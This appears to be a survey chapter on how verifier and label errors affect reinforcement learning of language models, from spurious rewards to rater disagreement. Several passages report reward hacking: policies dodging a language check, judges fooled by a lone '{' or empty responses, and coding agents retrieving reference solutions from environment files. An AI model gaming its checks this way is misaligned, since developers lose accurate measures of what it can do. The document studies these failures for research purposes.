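In a variant of the near-miss experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers, so that the verifier accepted near misses only above the right number, or only below it. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start than the one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The researchers suggest that the one-sided range pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

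Suppose the right answer is 100 and the policy's answers scatter around its target with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, the policy earns the most reward by aiming at 100. If the verifier accepts only 100 to 110, aiming at 100 earns the reward about half the time and aiming at 105 earns it about 95 percent of the time, so the policy does best by aiming at a wrong answer.

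In another experiment, an extremely high rate of false negatives did surprisingly little harm. The verifier rejected every answer that its software identified as English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Only correct answers that passed the language check earned the reward, so the updates favored them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language check by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. This was possible because some correct answers could still pass the check. If a verifier rejects every correct answer in a subject, the policy can't learn that subject from the reward.

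### Weak tests that did little harm

Errors in real verifiers may be harder to exploit than planted ones. Zhang tested this with the weak MBPP programming tests, and registered his main hypotheses and thresholds in advance. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises, using either the original tests or the extra ones from the extended version, with five runs of 400 steps for each set of tests. He kept everything else the same, and used the extra tests to score both groups of runs on exercises outside the training set.

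The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On the held-out exercises, the policies trained with the extra tests did only 0.20 points better, with a 90 percent confidence interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the starting model to find exercises with weak original tests. On the exercises this check flagged, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

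One reason for the small effect is that these errors had no common trigger. If a checker accepts numbers close to the right one, near misses earn reward on every sum, but a wrong program that passes the few tests for one exercise is usually useless for the next. Even within the exercise that produced the most such errors, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different. Models without reinforcement learning already made the same kinds of mistake on most of the exercises he checked. When a group contained both correct programs and wrong ones that passed, they got the same advantage, so the reward did not favor the wrong ones. In about 12 percent of groups with any rewarded program, though, every rewarded program failed the extra tests. The policy could therefore have learned from these errors, but their share of rewarded programs did not grow.

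Zhang repeated the comparison with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B and again found no meaningful loss on held-out exercises. Runs of 800 steps with these two models also showed no growth in the errors, although a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs. Training improved the first model by only about two points on the held-out exercises, and the confidence interval does not rule out a loss of about a third of that gain from the weak tests. Only about half of the apparent false positives were really wrong, so the 8.37 points overstate the flaws in the original tests.

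In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) tested whether it matters that many problems share the same error. They trained a tiny network of about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplications. The verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, so the false-positive rate stayed fixed while they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. With GRPO, the wrong answers' share of accepted responses fell by 10 percentage points when each problem had a different wrong answer, and rose by 66 points when all the problems shared one.

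This happens because all problems use the same parameters. Accepting an answer on one problem makes that answer more likely on the others too, and rejecting it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing an answer no longer mattered. They suggest this effect of shared parameters may explain why the MBPP errors were harmless, but they did not test it on a language model. It also only partly fits Zhang's results, because it implies that isolated errors should become rarer, and in most of his runs their share stayed about the same.

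### How policies find errors in real verifiers

Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" in place of an answer. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of 14 such responses a policy would exploit first. Their measure, exposure, is the expected number of rewarded uses per training step:

exposure = responses per step × share using the pattern × share of those accepted

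If a pattern appears in 2 percent of the 256 responses in each step, and the judge wrongly accepts 60 percent of the responses that contain it, then about 3 responses per step are wrongly rewarded.

These patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which was too rare to study, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples that contained them. In the main experiment, policies exploited a judge in 12 runs. The pattern with the highest exposure spread first in all 12, while the pattern that the judge accepted most often spread first in only six. All 14 patterns replace the solution, so they differ much less in how compatible they are with correct work than in how often they appear and succeed.

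Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted pattern is often the only rewarded response in its group and so gets a large advantage. Successful patterns had typically been rewarded several hundred times before they spread, so a run can look normal for a long time. In one run described in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), the policy wrote coherent mathematical solutions for 149 steps, but by step 170 it had collapsed to empty responses because the judge accepted empty responses.

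Larger systems also find errors that nobody planted. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which coding agents recovered the reference solution from files left in their environment. In one set of tasks, they did this in 12.33 percent of all attempts and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. Searching the environment for the solution works on many tasks, while a program that passes one exercise's weak tests helps only on that exercise. Checks before training don't find all such errors. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run, even though the environments had been audited beforehand.

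### Occasional use of a trusted verifier

If a trusted verifier is too expensive to use on every response, a developer might use it only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues alternated between a flawed verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier every 10 steps turned the plateaus mostly into delays, and slowed the "python" collapse but did not stop it. Preventing that collapse required the perfect verifier every second step. In a run of 500 steps with 256 responses each, the two schedules require 12,800 and 64,000 trusted verdicts, which would be a lot of work for human checkers.

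In most of these runs, the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and the flawed verifier's false-positive rate still rose to 100 percent. The flawed verifier then accepted every response and had no further effect on training, so all later improvement came from the steps with the perfect verifier.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, checked individual responses instead of whole steps. Their method makes responses that fail the check less likely, but first removes the part of the update that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, any probability that the accepted errors lose must then go to correct responses. They tested the method on a task where Qwen2-0.5B had to replace digits according to rules, while the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint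 with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of responses, but only 2.2 percent were correct. Checking a quarter of the accepted responses raised the share of correct responses to 95.2 percent, and checking all of them raised it to 97.2 percent. This was an easy case for the method, since the checks were always right and the prompts contained a single, obvious shortcut.

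Moya and colleagues also proved that the flawed verifier's verdicts can't replace such checks, because a run in which every accepted response is correct can produce exactly the same responses, rewards and updates as a run in which some are wrong. Telling the two runs apart requires some outside knowledge of what is correct.

Developers of large agents have adopted a similar approach. During the training of *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a grader checked each group of attempts for reward hacking and set the reward of confirmed cases to zero before the advantages were computed. Confirmed cases stayed below 2 percent of attempts throughout the run, but the grader may have missed others.

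### Structure and rate

Gupta and Joshi conclude from 58 studies that the structure of an error determines what kind of outcome training has, while its rate determines how large the harm is. The best evidence for the role of structure comes from comparisons in which the rate can't explain the result. The one-sided tolerance did more harm than the symmetric one despite a lower initial error rate, and Li and colleagues got opposite results at the same rate.

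The conclusion holds best for rates measured before training. Once a policy has learned to exploit an error, the false-positive rate on its own responses is close to 100 percent, so measuring it at that point does reveal the problem. Rates also affect the kind of outcome, not only how much harm the errors do. Training collapsed when "python" was always accepted, but was almost normal when it was accepted half the time. Even with random errors, learning stops when J reaches zero and reverses when J is negative.

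*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of error in one setting. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to name the features of a request that made an access-control program allow or block it. Software could compute the true score exactly. The model scored 0.731 at the start. After 150 steps of training with the exact score, it scored 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

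One flawed verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. The policy learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features, and the true score fell to 0.667 and 0.639 while the verifier's own score rose above 0.9. Another verifier used an outdated copy of the access rules. It often gave the wrong score but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and its runs ended at 0.875 and 0.840, about as high as with the exact score. These results support the survey's conclusion. But in this setting, random errors in reading which features the explanation named did about as much damage as the exploited error when they occurred at a rate of 15 percent per feature, lowering the true score to 0.678 and 0.648. At 5 percent, the true score rose to 0.821.

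Gupta and Joshi call the evidence narrow. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, few used models larger than 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Several central results come from one run or one pairing of policy and judge. The main findings don't depend entirely on Qwen, since Egashira and colleagues saw the same three patterns in OLMo, and Zhang's results held for models from two other families. Arunkumar and colleagues found that Phi-3.5-mini also learned to pad its explanations, but the damage was smaller, and from a weaker starting point it was too small to distinguish from zero.

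Model families may still differ in how readily they exploit an error. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that first fine-tuned six models on examples, 1.2 percent of which contained reward hacking. Two Qwen models soon began to hack during reinforcement learning, while the other four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, did so little or not at all. Results from Qwen may therefore exaggerate the risk for some other models of similar size. Experiments on small tasks could instead understate the risk, because a model that only adds numbers has no files to search for the answer. The reports on large agents show that policies do use such opportunities, but they don't include a matching run with a correct verifier, so they can't show how much the errors reduced the agents' ability.

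## Wrong answer keys and uninformative rewards

A wrong answer key causes a systematic error that depends on the problem, not on the style of the response. In 2025, training a popular model only on wrong keys, or on rewards that ignore the answer, raised its score on a standard mathematics benchmark almost as much as training on correct rewards did. Such training should give a model no way to learn which answers are right, and researchers still disagree about why the score rose. A later audit found that many of the supposedly wrong keys were right.

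### Gains without correct rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, varying only the reward between runs. The format reward went to any response with something inside a box. The random reward went to each response with a probability of one half. For the wrong-label reward, the researchers kept only the problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that answer. The table shows how much each reward added to the model's starting score of 49.4 percent on MATH-500.

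| Reward given for | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 |
| Any boxed answer | 13.8 |

A random reward has a J of zero, so the formula for random errors predicts random drift. The runs did drift at first, but then improved. Changing the probability of reward to 0.1, 30 or 70 percent affected when the improvement began, but the score still rose by 15 to 20 points.

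The gains depended on the model and the test. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from the random and wrong-label rewards, and some got worse. The AIME 2025 competition was held after the developers had finished collecting training data for all the models. On that test, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others, which changed the Qwen model's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The starting score on MATH-500 was also easy to beat. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that replacing the default prompt with an irrelevant one raised it by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in a critique of several such papers that training said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt.

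### Clipping and the habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's use of Python code in its responses. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 responses included code, which the model could not run, so it predicted the output itself. Responses with code were correct 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6 percent. Averaged across the different rewards, problems on which the model switched from prose to code accounted for 58 percent of the improvement.

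The researchers also produced the effect directly by making every response begin with a sentence that announced a Python solution. This raised the untrained model's score from 49.4 to 64.4 percent but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8 to 15.2 percent. When they rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared. The MATH-500 gain from wrong labels remained under the same restriction, so training must also have strengthened other useful habits, possibly including less repetition.

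None of this explains why a random reward would favor code, since it rewards and penalizes code equally often. Shao and colleagues attribute the bias to GRPO's clipping, which limits large changes in probability. With the usual setting, training stops pushing a rewarded token upward once its probability has grown by 20 percent. A token that starts at 2 percent reaches this limit at 2.4 percent. A token that starts at 85 percent would reach it only at 102 percent, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. Clipping can still stop its fall at 68 percent. Over many random updates, this asymmetry would favor whatever the model already tends to write. In runs of 650 steps without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, though some runs improved by chance.

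Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and got the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens, and they calculated that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio of typical sizes isn't quite the right comparison, because the unclipped part of a random update averages out over many batches, while a small bias in a constant direction can add up. The runs without clipping are better evidence against the clipping explanation, but both groups found that such runs vary widely.

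### Remembered benchmark problems

Random rewards might also make the model more likely to recite solutions from its pretraining data. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8 percent. On a benchmark that didn't overlap with the pretraining data, only correct rewards gave the Qwen model stable gains.

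Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5 for recall of memorized solutions. After training with spurious rewards, the model assigned higher probability to the answer tokens but modelled the prompt less well. They found that middle layers 18 to 20 trigger retrieval of a memorized solution and that later layers adapt to it.

Memorization would explain why the Qwen model gained so much on MATH-500 and so little on AIME 2025. It can't explain every reported gain, because random rewards have also raised scores on newly generated problems.

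### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already good at the training problems. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before an unclipped run became unstable. It also improved steadily when trained on hard competition problems, on which Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress. However, the researchers report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so the MATH-500 gain does not show whether the model improved because it was strong or because it remembered the benchmark. They note that a weaker Qwen model, which may also have been trained on the benchmark, gained less.

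Their mathematical argument measures how much reward the correct rollouts lose when coin flips replace a perfect verifier. If n of the G rollouts in a group are correct, the expected loss, measured in rewards relative to the group's mean, is

n(G − n) / G

In a group of 16, this loss is 4 when half the rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, and its variance shrinks in the same way. A strong model therefore loses less and trains more smoothly. But the loss is also 1.75 when only 2 rollouts are correct. It equals the total that the correct rollouts would have received from a perfect verifier, so with coin-flip rewards they receive zero on average. The formula can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why they would improve it.

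In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on identical saved rollouts with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add curated, task-focused data. On rollouts from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On rollouts from the later version, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Both learners received the same number of correct responses that happened to be rewarded, so that number can't explain the difference between them.

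In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. When they made the whole prompt random, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. Training seems to strengthen a way of responding that the instruction evokes, even if there is no problem to solve.

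The best runs can misrepresent the usual effect of random rewards. The later version's best run on the earlier version's rollouts rose from 13.5 to 80 percent. The other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average, so the best run accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain across all 16. Choosing the best run by test accuracy also uses information about correctness that the reward did not contain.

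The explanations are compatible, and no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes. Whichever of them hold, a rise in Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a new reward is informative, unless the rise is larger than random and format rewards produce and also appears in other model families.

### Wrong labels that were right

The wrong-label result had a separate flaw. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the software failed to recognize an equivalent form of the correct answer.

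To clean the whole set, they asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with these answers using a rule-based verifier, and had GPT-5 check for equivalent answers that the verifier missed. They corrected GPT-5's instructions after inspecting samples, and found no mistakes in a final sample of 100. The procedure removed 16.4 percent of the labels and left 12,769 problems with wrong labels. If GPT-5 Pro listed a wrong answer as valid, the only effect was the removal of a usable wrong label.

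Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct labels or with the remaining wrong ones. Compared with correct labels, the wrong labels lowered final accuracy by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another mathematics competition. Training with wrong labels did no better than rewarding any boxed answer. Mixing correct and wrong labels gave intermediate results. Average accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, compared with 9.8 points when all were wrong.

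In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the gap between training on correct and wrong labels was only 5 points on MATH-500. Cleaning the labels probably explains part of the increase to 9 points in Zhu and Kang's experiments, but the two groups also trained differently. Zhu and Kang trained for about 600 steps, and their policy with wrong labels peaked near step 200 and then declined, while the policy with correct labels kept improving. A shorter run would therefore have shown a smaller gap. Their results are still consistent with part of the original finding, because the policy trained on wrong labels solved more problems on its first attempt than the starting model.

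They also tested five changes to GRPO with half the labels wrong. Two were Dr. GRPO and the forward correction for false negatives, which they gave the true error rate. The other three changed the clipping rule, skipped groups whose rewards were all equal, corrected for differences between the sampling and training software, or combined some of these. None beat ordinary GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels.

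This failure is unsurprising given how the methods work. The correction relies on errors being random, but a wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time. Skipping groups with equal rewards removes the cases where a wrong label has no effect and keeps those where some but not all rollouts match it.

### A model rewarded for its own mistakes

The wrong labels in these experiments were answers the model had given, so it could easily produce them again. Zhu and Kang found that the average training reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong labels as with the correct ones. Part of this difference existed from the start, because the model tended to get these problems wrong. They describe a confirmation bias loop in which training rewards the policy for a mistake it already tends to make, the mistake becomes more common, and the policy samples fewer alternatives that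 might lead to the right answer. Consistent with this, the responses became shorter and less varied. On AIME, they averaged 932 tokens with wrong labels and 1,343 with correct ones.

The loop also shows up in pass@k. The policy trained on wrong labels beat the starting model on a single attempt but fell up to 6.1 points behind it when both had several attempts, a loss that single-attempt accuracy alone would not reveal. The policy had become more consistent, perhaps by using the expected format more often, but had lost solutions that the starting model would occasionally find. Training on correct labels improved pass@k at every k.

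Using arbitrary answers as keys did more harm than using the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as the key for each problem, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the starting model's, even though they stopped training early. Such a key marks nearly every correct answer wrong, whereas a reward decided by coin flip goes to correct and wrong answers equally often.

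### Wrong answers that the policy can't produce

A wrong reference answer can mislead the policy only if one of its rollouts gives that answer. Suppose five of eight rollouts are correct, two give the wrong answer in the key, and one gives a different wrong answer. The two that match the key get an advantage of +1.73, and the other six, including all the correct ones, get −0.58. If no rollout matches the key, the policy learns nothing from the problem.

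The same distinction appears in J. For a problem with a wrong key, the false-negative rate is 1, so J is −f, where f is the share of wrong rollouts that match the key. J is zero if the policy never gives the key's answer, and becomes more negative the more often the policy gives it.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the two cases inactive and active labels. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems, replacing some answer keys either with strings the model was unlikely to write or with wrong answers from its current rollouts. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks. The model averaged 24.8 before training.

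| Share of labels wrong | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

With 90 percent of the labels inactive, only 80 problems had a usable key, but these were enough to raise the score by more than 11 points. With 90 percent active, the policy scored lower after training than before. At intermediate percentages, the two columns are close. The difference was larger on three tests outside mathematics. With half the labels wrong, the average score on those tests was 57.2 for inactive labels and 49.1 for active ones.

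Many competition problems have whole-number answers, so a rollout will sometimes match the random whole numbers that Zhu and Kang used as labels. A lone match gets a large advantage, whatever reasoning led to it, so these accidents may have taught the policy to guess. This could explain why the labels had such a severe effect, but Zhu and Kang did not test it. Yang and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing strings that the model would hardly ever write.

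Yang and colleagues also noticed that early in training, with half the keys wrong, the policy's most common answer became correct more often on wrongly labelled problems too, at nearly the same rate as on the others. They attribute this to shared parameters, since learning to solve one problem helps with similar ones. In a simplified version of their analysis, the correct answer gains on the wrong one if

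γ(1 − ρ) > ρ

where ρ is the share of wrong labels and γ measures how strongly an update on a correctly labelled problem carries over to a wrongly labelled one. (This version assumes that correct and wrong labels produce advantages of equal average size.) If γ is 0.5, the policy can tolerate wrong labels on up to a third of the problems. The full result also requires that the correct answer start out more probable than the wrong one. The labels in the Zhu and Kang experiment violated this condition, because the original researchers had selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong.

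### Annotation errors in database queries

Human mistakes in answer keys can differ from both kinds of artificial error. Zhu and Kang studied human mistakes in text-to-SQL, the task of translating a question into a query that retrieves the answer from a database. The reward depends on whether the policy's query returns the same result as the reference query. To write the reference query, an annotator must decide what an ambiguous question means and know how the database stores its data.

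Researchers examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, and corrected 372 of them (62 percent). One person proposed a correction for each faulty example and a second checked it, repeating the process until the correction passed. The researchers then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original or the corrected examples and tested them on a separately corrected test set. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples.

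This is stronger evidence than the mathematics experiment that wrong labels harm training, because the errors were real and the models came from four developers. The forward correction again gave no consistent improvement over GRPO on the uncorrected data, and its results were 5.1 to 16.3 points below those from training on corrected data. The training set had only 600 examples, and each model trained on the same errors ten times. The errors might do less damage in a larger dataset with fewer repetitions, but the experiment did not vary the dataset's size.

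### Majority votes as labels

When no answer key exists, a developer can use the policy's most common answer to each problem as the label. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) updates this label as the policy changes, and can train on a test's problems without seeing their answers. Gupta and Joshi report that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. Shao and colleagues found that the method produced large gains in Qwen models, but often none in other model families.

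Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of one such run, only 37 percent of the majority labels were correct, but 92 percent of the rewards were. To see how, suppose that all eight rollouts for a problem are wrong, two share an answer, and the other six each give a different one. The shared answer becomes the label, so the verifier rewards the two rollouts that gave it and gives the other six no reward. Six of the eight rewards are correct, because those six wrong rollouts should get no reward. But both rewarded rollouts are also wrong, and the update makes their shared answer more likely.

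If training affected each problem separately, majority voting would tend to make the policy always right on problems where the correct answer was already the most common, and always wrong on the rest. Average accuracy could rise at first because many problems are in the first group. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on about 26 percent of MATH-500 problems and 73 percent of AIME 2024 problems. In another study, of three models, training caused the policies to lose the ability to solve 21.6 percent of problems and learn to solve 0.7 percent, while single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose.

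The early gains don't last when training continues on a large set of problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a comparison in which every reward based only on the policy's own outputs eventually led to collapse, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority-vote rewards, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within roughly 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. In a separate study, the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent as the reward rose. The reward measures only agreement, so a policy that answered 0 to every problem would receive the maximum. Once all rollouts agree, their advantages are zero and the reward can no longer correct a wrong answer.

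### What a few trusted labels add

A limited amount of outside checking can prevent much of this damage. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, obtaining correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when the method selected the problems, but not when they were selected at random. Labels are probably most useful on problems where most of the policy's answers agree but are wrong, and a random sample includes many problems where the majority answer is already right.

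Another method accepted a majority answer only if a Lean proof supported it. For one model, the average score on nine benchmarks was 35.40, compared with 35.56 for training on correct answers, and two other models gave similarly close results. Of the answers this check accepted, 84.5 percent were correct. A third method used a much weaker verifier, with a precision of 25 to 39 percent, to weight the votes. Weighted voting can tolerate many of the verifier's mistakes, and it beat plain majority voting for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Using the same verifier to discard answers, which can remove correct ones entirely, made the results worse.

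Yang and colleagues combined majority votes with a partly wrong answer key. Their method keeps the original label for the first few passes through the data, then replaces it with the majority answer if that answer has been gaining support and has been the most common one over the course of training. With half the original labels wrong, this raised the average mathematics score from 36.1 to 44.9 for inactive labels and from 35.5 to 41.9 for active ones. TTRL, which ignored the key, reached 36.9. The correct half of the key therefore helped, even though the method had no information about which labels were correct. With 90 percent of the labels wrong and active, however, the method reached only 25.1, about where the model had started.

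## When raters disagree or no answer is correct

Correcting an answer key, or voting on one, helps only if the prompt has a right answer, as a mathematics problem usually does. When a user asks for advice or a poem, two careful people may choose different replies, and further checking won't show that either was mistaken.

Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, calls such differences human label variation and distinguishes them from errors, such as those caused by inattention. More careful rating removes errors but not variation, because the raters have already given their best judgment.

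### Telling an error from a disagreement

Showing raters the same pair again some weeks later is one way to tell whether their disagreements come from independent slips or stable preferences. OpenAI's raters agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. If slips caused all of their disagreements, a rater would also agree with their own earlier choices only about 73 percent of the time, whereas if stable preferences caused all of them, the rater would repeat every choice.

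Suppose that raters in fact repeat 90 percent of their choices. With slips at rate e, a rater repeats himself with probability (1 − e)² + e², so e is about 5 percent. If two raters' real preferences agree on a share a of the pairs, their recorded choices agree with probability

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a)

Setting this to 0.73 gives a = 0.79, so perfectly careful rating would raise agreement only from 73 to 79 percent. Raters would still disagree 21 percent of the time.

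A rater who misunderstands a fact will repeat the mistake, so consistent ratings can still be wrong. Even a careful rater may choose inconsistently between two replies that seem equally good, so raters need the option of marking a tie.

Adding context shows whether the prompt left something out. Raters may disagree about whether gold or silver makes the better gift, then agree once they learn that the recipient wears only silver. Similarly, if raters disagree about which of two explanations is better but agree when told to judge only accuracy, they had been applying different standards. The new label is then correct only by the standard of accuracy. If they still disagree about a matter of fact, at least one of them is wrong, and an expert may be able to settle it.

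Adding raters establishes which reply most people choose, but not why the others disagree, because independent mistakes and a real minority preference can produce the same split. The extra ratings point to a real disagreement only if they show a pattern, such as the same people choosing the shorter reply across many pairs.

### Why a correct label may not exist

A task may have many equally good answers. Hundreds of names would suit a grey cat, for example, so if a rater labels Ash as better than Misty, the label reflects little more than chance.

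Raters who hold different standards may choose different answers, each right by the rater's own standard. When a user asks what Schrödinger's cat is, a rater who has studied physics may prefer a technical explanation, while a newcomer may prefer a simple one.

Raters may disagree because the prompt omits information they need to choose between replies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, give the example of a user who asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One reply described the database's strengths, while the other displayed a command prompt. The better reply depends on whether the user wanted a description or a simulation, which the model could find out by asking one question.

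Finally, the person may not yet know what they want. Someone who requests a wedding speech may realize she wants a funnier one only after reading a draft. A clarifying question beforehand would not have helped, because she did not know the answer yet. What people look for in a search can change in the same way.

### What raters disagree about

Zhang and colleagues studied individual ratings from two datasets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has four raters for each of about 10,000 pairs of responses, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of about 12,000. The researchers called a pair divided if raters preferred different responses, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Raters were divided on 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2.

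The researchers then examined samples of divided pairs and recorded likely causes. The table gives the percentage of these pairs with each cause. A pair can have several causes, and the table leaves out disputes about refusals.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38 | 44 |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20 | 32 |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20 | 22 |
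| Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Technical complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Mistakes or defects in a response | 14 | 24 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements reflect individual preferences and not rater error. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. The last row concerns faults in the responses, which raters may overlook or weigh differently, and no category covers careless choices. Nearly any two responses also differ in length or format, whether or not the difference influenced a rater. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes, with a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study shows that most of the disagreements have a reasonable explanation, but only a second round of ratings could show how many would persist.

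### A 60–40 split in training

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer reply A to reply B, 40 percent prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. If a developer keeps only the majority's choice, every label on this pair favors A. The loss keeps falling as the gap between the two replies' scores grows, so training pushes the reward model toward certainty that A is better, as if the other 40 percent had been wrong. If the developer keeps every rater's label, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and the reward model gives A a 60 percent chance of winning. The same gap could also result if more than 60 percent of people preferred A and random errors flipped some of the labels.

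The next stage of training may not preserve this compromise. With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β. If the starting model gives the two replies equally often, the trained policy gives A 60 percent of the time at β = 1 and 98 percent of the time at β = 0.1. In GRPO, the size of the reward gap has no effect on the advantages if a group contains only these two replies. With four rollouts of each, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1, whether 60 percent of people prefer A or 99 percent do.

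Real reward models often miss the compromise as well. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict HelpSteer2's five-point ratings, after combining the raters' scores for each response. On new pairs of responses, its two scores differed by an average of 1.57 points when the raters agreed on a winner, 1.34 when each response had raters who strongly preferred it, and 0.86 when most raters saw a tie. These averages ignore which response scored higher, so random prediction errors make all of them larger. That can't explain why the average for divided pairs was closer to the average for agreed pairs than to the average for ties.

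Training on every rater's label did not solve the problem, although in theory it should shrink the reward gap between two responses when raters disagree about which is better. For a new pair, this requires the reward model to predict that people will disagree. Language-model judges also tended to pick a winner where people disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found that this penalized models for asking users to clarify a vague request.

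### How conflicting preferences add up

With three or more responses, a reward model can favor one even though most raters prefer another. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count when choices depend on hidden context. Hidden context is anything that influences the rater but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives, averaged over all of them.

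This example restates a case from their proof with ten raters. Six rank the replies A, B, C from best to worst, three rank them B, C, A, and one ranks them C, B, A. The table shows the percentage of raters who prefer each row's reply to each column's.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 90 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 10 | – | 25 |

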